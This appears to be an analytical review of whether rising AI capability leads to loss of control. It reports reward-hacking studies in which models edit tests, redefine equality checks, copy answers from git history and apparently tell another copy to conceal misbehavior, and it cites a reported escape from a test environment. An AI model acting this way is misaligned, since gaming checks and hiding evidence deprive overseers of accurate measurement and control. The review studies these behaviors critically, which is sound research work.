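Experiments on language models of different sizes give conflicting results on whether larger models exploit flawed rewards more. In one training environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the flawed reward 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that process images as well as text, found that larger models exploited flawed rewards less. Even with 32 billion parameters and the better reward design, though, the lowest rate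 was 11.9%.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking is behavior that scores well on the measured target while defeating the target's purpose. Programming offers clear cases because automatic tests decide whether a program passes, and an agent can often tamper with those tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters such tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while an altered test requires it to reject 7. Only a program that violates the instructions can pass, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5, which performed best on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects when the researchers changed one expected value, and on 54% when they added a contradictory test. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained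 problems with one changed value. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others redefined the "equals" operation so that every comparison came out true.

On the tasks from real projects, more capable models generally cheated more, as the argument implies. The design exaggerates this trend somewhat, because a weak model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. But among Anthropic's models, the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

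How often models cheated depended at least as much on the circumstances as on the model. On one set of short problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the contradictory tests from real projects, Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag the task for a person. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered honest performance.

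When models can succeed honestly, the relation with capability tends to reverse:

- *SpecBench* (2026) compares scores on tests that an agent can see with scores on tests it can't. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, though none had a gap of zero.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems.
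- In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks without a single exploit.

Much of this evidence may have a simple explanation: stronger models can solve more tasks honestly, so they have less occasion to cheat. *EvilGenie* can't rule out that hacking moves to harder tasks as models improve. In that case, models would hack less on a fixed test but still hack on the harder work people gave them.

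The effect on measurement can be large. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried in June to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such runs:

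| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so the cheating left the evaluators unsure how capable the model was, which anyone forecasting the next model needs to know.

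### Generations that cheat less

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and used language models as judges to decide which passes involved deliberate exploitation. The largest changes came on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software. Agents could often find the official solution in a project's git history, the stored record of its changes. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which at least one run was a confirmed exploit:

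| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise fits the argument, but the fall contradicts any simple version of it. Fable 5 had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the fall can't be explained by which tasks the latest models passed. The rate didn't fall on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it was 1.5% for Fable 5 and 3.0% for Fable 5.1, a difference too small to mean much.

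The evidence doesn't establish that training against the behavior is the explanation, though it is an obvious one. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute the result to better alignment because they did not standardize the test conditions, and some agents may have had access to the git history or the internet when others didn't.

Anthropic's own tests suggest a narrower change. On impossible programming tasks, Opus 4.7 cheated 45% of the time by default, the same rate as Opus 4.6, according to a summary of the company's report by the technology site All Things How. When told not to cheat, Opus 4.7 did so 12.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The newer model followed the instruction better but was no more honest without it. Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in both conditions, at 37.5% by default and 20% when told not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary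 of Anthropic's report on that model. Because these tasks have no honest solution, greater skill at finding honest solutions can't explain the lower rates.

Training can change how often models use exploits, in either direction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of the field, reports that DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The review treats the comparison as suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models.

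A fall in detected cheating could also mean that models have learned to hide it. METR warned in its June post that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer visible faults. Some of the incidents OpenAI had shared with METR involved the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. But concealment is a poor explanation for the fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because most of the exploits that disappeared there involved copying from git history. An agent can omit its motives from its written reasoning, but it has to run a command to read the history, and Luo and colleagues scanned the logs for such commands.

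Whatever the cause, OpenAI's models went from 2% to 68% and then to 0% on one benchmark. Extrapolating from the first two figures would have produced a badly wrong forecast of the third.

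## The case that more power does not by itself mean less control

The latest models exploited SWE-Bench Pro far less than their weaker predecessors, so capability can't be the only thing that determines how models behave. Researchers who doubt that greater capability makes people lose control make a similar point about control in general, and their arguments don't depend on one another. Some argue that people decide how much power a system gets, others that developers can adjust every part of a model, and others that a more capable model better understands what people want.

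### People decide how much power a system gets

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared path as a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads people to lose control of them. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, which leaves two places to break the chain. They say that people who fear superintelligence see no hope of keeping power away from capable systems, and so try to align systems that are already powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capability from turning into power, and they expect little from alignment.

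They use phishing to explain their doubts about alignment. In phishing, a fraudster sends emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. If he asks a model to write a persuasive email, the model can't tell his request from a marketer's, because the evidence of fraud is in his own software. A safeguard inside the model will either block the marketer or let the fraudster through, a problem that an email filter at the victim's company doesn't have.

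They therefore favor safeguards that are mostly outside the model, such as limited permissions and monitoring. They also favor formal verification, which is mathematical proof that code meets its specification. They don't want a person to approve every action. In most cases, they argue, the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or a competitor with a faster and less safe system would win.

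Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very clever system would not necessarily get around such limits, because the people who set them will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They accept that chess is an exception, since a player assisted by a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. If most important work were like chess, people would add little to what AI could do alone, but they expect few real tasks to be like that. As a test of this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

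The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, answers that both predictions are already failing. The post cites Forecasting Research Institute figures that put language models ahead of the median member of the public and about 20% behind the best human forecasters. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, persuaded them more often than human debaters did. Neither result refutes the predictions as worded. The first prediction is about trained forecasters, and the models hadn't yet caught up with them. The debate experiment didn't require people to give anything up when they changed their minds. But the forecasting gap is small, given that the first prediction claims a lasting human limit.

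Another objection is that a capable system may take power that nobody gave it. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dan Shipper, who blames failed controls: OpenAI had given an unusually persistent model a hacking task without the usual cyber safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies.

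Shipper's reading fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they recommend better controls. It also shows that their argument leaves out how a limit that holds against a weak model can fail against one that is good at finding gaps. Holding a system's power constant therefore takes more work as capability rises, because people have to keep strengthening the limits.

### Whether people will delegate more as systems improve

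People may hand power to AI systems even if no system ever takes it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the normal way organizations adopt technology keeps people from doing this too early. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. People trust a system with large tasks only after it behaves well in small ones, so a system that takes orders too literally would never be given large tasks.

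But a system gets more power by passing those tests. As its capability rises, its record improves and people grant it more permissions, so capability and power rise together even if no one is reckless. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) noted that more competent systems are not necessarily more trustworthy, yet users are increasingly willing to deploy them in high-stakes settings.

Suppose an insurer has an AI agent settle 1,000 claims a month (the numbers here are invented). The agent gets 2% of them wrong, but staff check every claim and catch nine errors in ten, so two of the 20 errors reach customers. A better agent gets only 0.1% wrong, so the insurer lets it settle 100,000 claims a month and stops checking them. Now 100 errors reach customers, 50 times as many as before, even though the new agent's error rate is one-twentieth of the old one's.

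The insurer's decision may be sensible, since checking 100,000 claims to find 100 mistakes could cost more than the mistakes do. The insurer also still has control, because it can switch the agent off. But if it then dismisses the people who knew how to settle claims, its control weakens even though the agent never disobeyed an instruction, because switching the agent off would mean settling no claims.

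Narayanan and Kapoor describe letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end as "an ever-present temptation" and say that giving in to it makes systems harder to understand and control. They expect the added risk to naturally limit this, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

Their best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which reportedly had the most cautious safety culture of the four companies they compare, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its license, which they consider a major reason it fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote, and they left open how much its approach would hurt it.

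These companies bore the consequences of their own mistakes. When a car hits someone, people can tell whose car it was, and a regulator can revoke the company's license. Narayanan and Kapoor describe social media as a different case. Companies competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms and arguably neglected safety, while researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do. The natural check is therefore weaker when people can't trace the harm to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and armies are under more pressure than most organizations to act before a rival does.

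Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical software company Epic. The tool had seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why hospitals and other high-stakes users adopt complex models slowly. But it also shows that good test results can get a bad system into hospitals, where its errors can kill patients.

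In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a critic understands him to expect that AI will make most of the decisions of an executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. If the critic is right, the claim that people will stay in control must mean that they can still overrule AI systems even when those systems make most of the decisions.

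In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a few dozen cooperating agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900. Their article appeared in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. They criticized the claim, partly because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and Google hadn't released the code. But they accepted growing evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Google had also found agents apparently cheating in an earlier run and added measures to stop them, including an agent to detect cheating. Google was therefore delegating more and supervising more at the same time, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, though this example doesn't show whether supervision will keep up with delegation.

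### What competition does to the argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that supervision won't keep up everywhere. In Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, he supposes for the sake of argument that there is an easy technical way to control AI, and he still expects an AI takeover. Some people won't use the method. He lists several kinds:

- people who want some result badly, such as winning a war or making money, and decide that an AI that wants it just as badly is the best way to get it
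- people who come to think it unethical to build AI with no aspirations of its own
- people who trust a guardrail that doesn't work
- a few who would accept human extinction because they see AI as the next step in evolution

He concludes that the world will contain both closely supervised systems and systems that seek power without restraint. The outcome then depends partly on whether attack or defense is easier, and he leans toward pessimism.

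In another May 2026 newsletter essay, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. They also say that rivals, especially governments, can match the most capable models within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. They infer that restricting access to capable models will fail and that governments should invest in resilience, which means strengthening whatever attackers might target.

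If they are right, thousands of companies, governments and criminals each decide how much power to give their AI systems, and a careful company's limits apply only to its own. The first argument is therefore persuasive about what a hospital or an airline can do with a system it has bought. It holds for the whole world only if careful users with good defenses can also contain the damage done by careless ones. Kapoor and Narayanan published both essays before the July incident, so they did not take it into account.

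### Developers can adjust every weight

Machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can observe and modify everything inside an AI model, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and they write that most people turn out reasonably well even with these crude tools. In their view, developers' full access lets them calculate exactly which changes to a model would produce the desired behavior. Belrose and Pope put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%.

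The method they have in mind is gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training a model. If L is the model's error on a training example and w is one of its weights, the basic rule is

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how much the error changes when the weight rises slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose L = (w − 3)² and w is 1. The derivative is 2(w − 3) = −4. With η = 0.1, the new weight is 1.4, and the error falls from 4 to 2.56. In a large model, the algorithm does this for billions of weights at once without anyone having to know what any of them does.

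Critics replied that having access to a model doesn't mean understanding it. Byrnes pointed out that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it doesn't answer "banana." By contrast, if an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why quite quickly. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and knowing what is going on in them. He added that whatever researchers learn about the inside of a model will probably help them make it more capable before it helps them make it safe.

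In the comments under that post, Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood. His argument was that an algorithm with access to a model's weights controls the model's behavior better than one without it, even when the algorithm's user has no idea how the model works. He said it had almost nothing to do with understanding models.

Pope is right about this, and the example with one weight shows why. But gradient descent reduces whatever error the developers have defined. If L measures the wrong thing, the algorithm still precisely adjusts billions of weights to reduce it. Access to the weights doesn't solve this problem of proxy goals, though it does make mistakes easier to fix once developers notice them.

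Belrose and Pope also argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill its users, training would tend to dismantle the plan, because the parts of the network that hold it could be used to reduce the model's error instead. Under the formula, gradient descent changes a weight only if changing it affects the error, so it would leave alone a hidden plan that has no effect on the error during training. Their argument therefore depends on how much holding the plan increases the error before the model acts on it. Byrnes observes that people can harbor a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, though he suspects that brains edit desires with a cruder method than gradient descent.

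He also disputes the comparison with children. He thinks people are kind mostly because of evolved drives, and that parents deserve little of the credit. If so, the fact that crude methods work on children is no evidence that better ones will work on AI. AI lacks those drives, and nobody knows how to write them down.

Belrose and Pope also argue that developers have the advantage of being able to repeat experiments. They can reset a model's memory and test it again in another situation, which no psychologist can do with a person. Byrnes objects that this holds for today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them, but not for the kind of AI he expects, which would learn continuously as brains do. A test result might no longer apply to such a system a few days later. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models, since developers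 could let the system learn in different environments during the tests and see what happens. That would work for changes that appear during a test, but Byrnes is more worried about values that shift over years.

### Capable systems are better at following instructions

Some of the skills that make an AI system useful also make it controllable. A system can't obey an instruction to stop, for example, unless it understands the instruction. Stricter instructions nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on one set of altered programming tests, and this depended on the model understanding what they prohibited. In 2023 Pope considered each of OpenAI's assistants up to GPT-4 more robustly aligned than the one before, and he saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse.

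But the trend hasn't been steady since Pope wrote. Exploits on SWE-Bench Pro rose before the latest models. An AI has to understand instructions to follow them, but understanding isn't enough. Soares makes this objection more generally. He says everyone agrees that a capable AI will be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care.

Pope replied that he and Belrose had made a different claim, about the order in which a model learns things. They argued that human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so a model will acquire them before it is capable enough to destroy civilization. This answers Soares's objection only if the connection between values and decisions holds in new situations. The imaginary robot that painted the ground red had also learned something easy to learn that worked in training.

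Obedience can also weaken control. Kolt cites research in which more powerful models had a greater tendency to give answers that reinforce the user's own preferences. If a manager asks whether a project is going well, an agent that has learned to please her may tell her what she hopes to hear. She would then know less about what the agent was doing, even though it seemed cooperative.

Control also depends on who gives the instructions. Many people cite jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developer tried to prevent, as proof that AI is hard to control. Belrose and Pope count them as a method of control, because a person is successfully directing the model. That is a fair reply to the fear that models will pursue plans of their own, but the developer has still lost control of the model to a stranger.

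This argument is hard to reconcile with the case for limited permissions. An assistant can judge what its user wants only if it knows a lot about her, which may require reading her mail and calendar. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such designs as violating the principle of least privilege, the rule in computer security that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. It is therefore hard for a company to strictly limit what an agent knows and also rely fully on its judgment.

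### Whether evidence from today's systems will carry over

All three arguments draw on systems that people can still supervise. Soares doubts that their evidence will hold for systems that people can't supervise. He notes that Newtonian mechanics had passed every test for generations and still gave wrong answers at very high energies. Scientists could recover from that failure by revising the theory. The first theory of how an AI thinks will face its real test when a system could actually overpower people, and people may not get a second attempt.

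Pope argues against one version of this worry, the "sharp left turn," in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalize to many new areas while its values fail to keep up. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, his essay against the premises of that scenario won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Proponents of the scenario often cite human evolution, which selected for having children but produced people who invented birth control. Pope replies that this happened for reasons that have no counterpart in machine learning. If he is right, the analogy no longer supports the fear, but he still needs evidence that control will carry over as AI systems become more capable.

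Belrose and Pope argue that people won't have to move to much more capable AI in one step, because each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. They see no obvious point at which this would have to end. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied in a comment on Byrnes's post that it depends on what "control" means. The process works if each generation really shares its developers' aims and passes them on. But if developers only monitor each generation closely enough to get useful work out of it safely, they have no guarantee about the next one. The systems might all behave well until they are doing tasks too hard for a person to check.

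Small chances of failure also add up. If each handover from one generation to the next succeeds 95% of the time, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. Developers who can detect and undo a failed handover will do much better than these figures, but to do that they must still be able to recognize a failure in a system more capable than they are.

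Narayanan and Kapoor limit their forecast to a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, and say they don't know what comes after it. They compare looking further ahead to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. That limit is reasonable, but it means they don't claim their safeguards will hold at every level of capability.

### What "by itself" concedes

The statement that greater capability does not by itself cause loss of control can mean that capability is not sufficient to cause it. People could, for example, keep a very capable system under control by not connecting it to anything. Hardly anyone denies this. Soares says that people could work out how to align AI if they had enough time to experiment, and Byrnes predicts disaster even after assuming that the technical problem is easy. Both can accept the statement and remain just as worried.

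The dispute is about what happens when capability rises in the world as it is, where other things change too. Let R be the risk of losing control, C capability, P the power that people grant, and S the strength of their safeguards. If R depends on the other three, and P and S change along with C, then the total effect of an increase in capability is

dR/dC = ∂R/∂C + (∂R/∂P)(dP/dC) + (∂R/∂S)(dS/dC)

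The first term is the effect of capability with permissions and safeguards held fixed, which is the most literal meaning of "by itself." Its sign is disputed, because a better understanding of instructions lowers the risk but greater skill at finding gaps in a safeguard raises it. The second term, the effect of delegation, is positive if people grant systems more power as the systems improve and if more power means more risk. The third is negative if people strengthen their safeguards as systems improve.

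Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model's added skill at finding gaps raises risk by 1 percentage point and its new permissions raise it by 3. If better safeguards remove 5 points, the overall risk falls by 1 point. If they remove only 2, it rises by 2. If the added skill brought no risk, capability would be harmless by itself, but the overall risk would still rise by 1 point in the second case.

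The stronger claim is that people will in practice improve their safeguards at least as fast as capability and delegation add to the risk, and will keep doing so with systems more capable than their supervisors. This remains in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the first half is the most likely outcome for the period they consider, but give no probability. Belrose and Pope defend both halves. They also allow, in the opening of their essay, which *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes, that future AI may think too fast for people to supervise directly. Their fallback is that it will be easy to give such a system human values. If it had those values and people couldn't correct or stop it, they would have lost control of it but would have no reason to fear it.

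## What conventional software shows about complexity and control

For decades, engineers have relied on programs too large for one person to read, so we can use their experience to test whether safeguards can keep up as systems do more. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a program with more features isn't more capable in the way that a stronger chess player is. But if complexity alone made systems unpredictable, ordinary software should become less predictable as it grows more complex. Most of the evidence is about predicting failures.

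### Larger programs and their defects

Shah and Morisio (2012), in *The Impact of Module Attributes on Project Defect Density*, examined the defects that came to light after release in 54 projects. In every type of project, the larger programs had fewer defects per thousand lines of code:

| Type of project | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed source | 4.67 | 2.38 | 1.60 |
| Open source | 6.15 | 5.27 | 1.22 |
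| Student | 4.55 | 1.40 | 1.20 |

The small closed-source projects averaged about 12,000 lines and the large ones about 437,000. At the rates in the table, a typical small project has about 57 defects and a typical large one about 700. The large project is 36 times as long but has only 12 times as many defects. If defects D grow with size S as D = aS^b, these two points give b = 0.7, so doubling a program's length multiplies its defects by about 1.6.

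A user who needs every part to work is still worse off with the large program. The groups are also small, with only six large closed-source projects, and Shah and Morisio suggest that larger projects may get more rigorous testing. If so, the figures show that people took more care as the programs grew, as the second camp expects, and not that size is harmless.

Engineers can know how many defects a program has without knowing where they are. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) studied five releases of Ericsson's software for mobile phone exchanges. The correlation between a module's length and its number of faults ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match, so length was a poor guide to where the faults were. Earlier faults were a much better guide. The correlation between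 the number of faults engineers found in a module in one round of testing and the number they found in the next was between 0.82 and 0.96.

The overall fault rate was fairly stable too, at 1.7 to 4.3 faults per thousand lines of code, although Ericsson reorganized the development teams several times. Faults also tend to cluster. In the open-source projects that Galinac Grbac and colleagues list, a fifth of the files or packages contained 60% to 82% of the faults. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found a few such clusters in other projects and attributed some of them to size after all.

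It is less clear whether testing reveals which modules will fail in use. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* reports that in the study the Ericsson researchers were repeating, almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that later had almost none in operation. The Ericsson data suggested the opposite, but those researchers had no records from operation and used faults from tests at customers' sites instead.

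### How programs change with age

The computer scientist Manny Lehman proposed a set of laws about software that people maintain for years. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) restates the first two. Under the law of continuing change, developers have to keep adapting a program or its users become less satisfied with it. Under the law of increasing complexity, these changes make the program more complex, which makes further changes harder. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) quotes Lehman's condition on the second law, that complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it."

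Early tests largely supported the laws, but *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis* notes that most covered closed-source software, often only one or a few systems. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), a study of the encryption library OpenSSL, cites several later studies in which three of the laws held for most but not all open-source projects. The web browser Mozilla is a well-known exception. Its developers redesigned it so that its parts depended less on one another, and that dependence stayed low as the browser grew.

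Mozilla's redesign is consistent with Lehman's second law, which says that complexity grows unless people work to contain it. The law therefore supports the first camp only if people stop doing that work, or if the work needed becomes more than they can do.

Lehman also expected growth to be statistically smooth, which would make a program's future size easy to forecast. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) tested this by measuring the entropy of open-source code, roughly the amount of information in it, after each recorded change. Nearly all the projects grew, but seldom smoothly. Entropy might barely move for 200 changes, or it might double and then drop by 10% to 50% within 50 changes.

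### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Average defect rates are a poor guide to rare disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Interaction is complex when small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled when each step follows so directly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because they come from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

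The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of parts. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interact, while one with 100 parts has 4,950. Splitting a program into smaller modules doesn't necessarily solve this, since Koru and El Emam (2010) found that smaller modules have proportionally more connections to other modules.

The failure of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 has both of Perrow's features. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed it in an official order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router was a program that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The trouble built up over nine years:

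1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.

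On August 1 the eighth server received orders with the flag set and started Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but this started Power Peg on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million.

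An engineer who knew all four facts could have predicted what the router would do. In the terms used for AI systems, the router had little capability but a great deal of power.

The SEC's findings are mostly about missing controls. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

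A simple rule that halts the router when 212 orders turn into thousands would have worked without anyone understanding Power Peg. On this point the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on limits of this kind, over Perrow, who was skeptical of added safeguards because they also add parts that can interact.

The Knight case fits less well with the expectation that the cost of errors will make companies careful. Knight stood to bear its own losses, and it had already had a warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed the system involved but, according to the SEC, didn't broadly consider whether its other systems had enough controls against erroneous orders.

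### Programs that come with a proof

In a few cases, engineers have gone beyond testing and proved that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is a small version of the kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can cause almost any kind of damage.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the proof. It establishes what logicians call refinement: everything the code can do is something the specification permits. If B stands for the set of possible behaviors, then

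B(code) ⊆ B(specification)

Any property that holds for every behavior in the larger set also holds for every behavior in the smaller one. The team could therefore prove many security properties about the short, abstract specification, and those properties also held for the code. For example, a program running on seL4 can't change data it has no permission to change. The proofs cover the C source code and the compiled program, but they assume that the hardware, the startup code and some hand-written assembly code work correctly.

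Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and the proof then revealed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The verification also took a lot of work. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, while the proofs and specifications have 480,000. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, although nine of those went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second kernel correct would take about six person-years. Changes to the kernel also require more proof work. One large addition took several person-months to design and build, and then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify again.

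Most software is far larger than 10,000 lines. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* proposes using the kernel to gain assurance about systems of around a million lines. If the kernel reliably keeps the parts of a system separate, engineers may need to verify only the few parts that safety depends on. The kernel's guarantee doesn't depend on how other programs behave, so an observer who can't predict an AI agent's next command could still know which files it can't alter, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. But the kernel can't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has, so an agent that is allowed to send payments can still send them to the wrong person.

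### What random testing found in compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared it with ordinary compilers.

Csmith is a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

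Csmith at first found wrong-code errors in CompCert too. Six were caused by errors in its front end, which the proof didn't cover. Another problem came from the specification, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one of the processor's instructions. But Csmith found no errors in the optimization stages, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

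The tradeoff for CompCert's reliability is that the programs it produces will tend to run more slowly than those from the widely used compilers GCC and Clang. John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, describes CompCert as only lightly optimizing compared with them.

Ordinary compilers became more reliable without being proved correct. Yang and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to generate a million random programs, which they ran through successive versions of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework on which Clang is built. LLVM's crash rate fell from 4.6% in version 1.9 to 0.002% in version 2.8. But some versions were much worse than the ones before them. GCC's crash rate rose from 0.05% to 4.8% when version 4.0 brought major internal changes, then fell to 0.0003% by version 4.5. LLVM's rate of wrong code jumped to 7.5% in version 2.4 and was back at 0.2% in the next version. These figures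 somewhat overstate the later versions' reliability, because the developers had been fixing bugs that Csmith had found. Even so, the sharp jumps show that a new version can't be assumed to be as reliable as the last.

### The aviation record

Airliners are a larger test, since they gained a great deal of software while flying became much safer. The jets of the 1960s had almost none. In modern fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and a common estimate for the Boeing 787 is 6.5 million lines of code. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that, over roughly the same period, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and pilot training also contributed to this improvement, but the growth of software clearly didn't prevent it.

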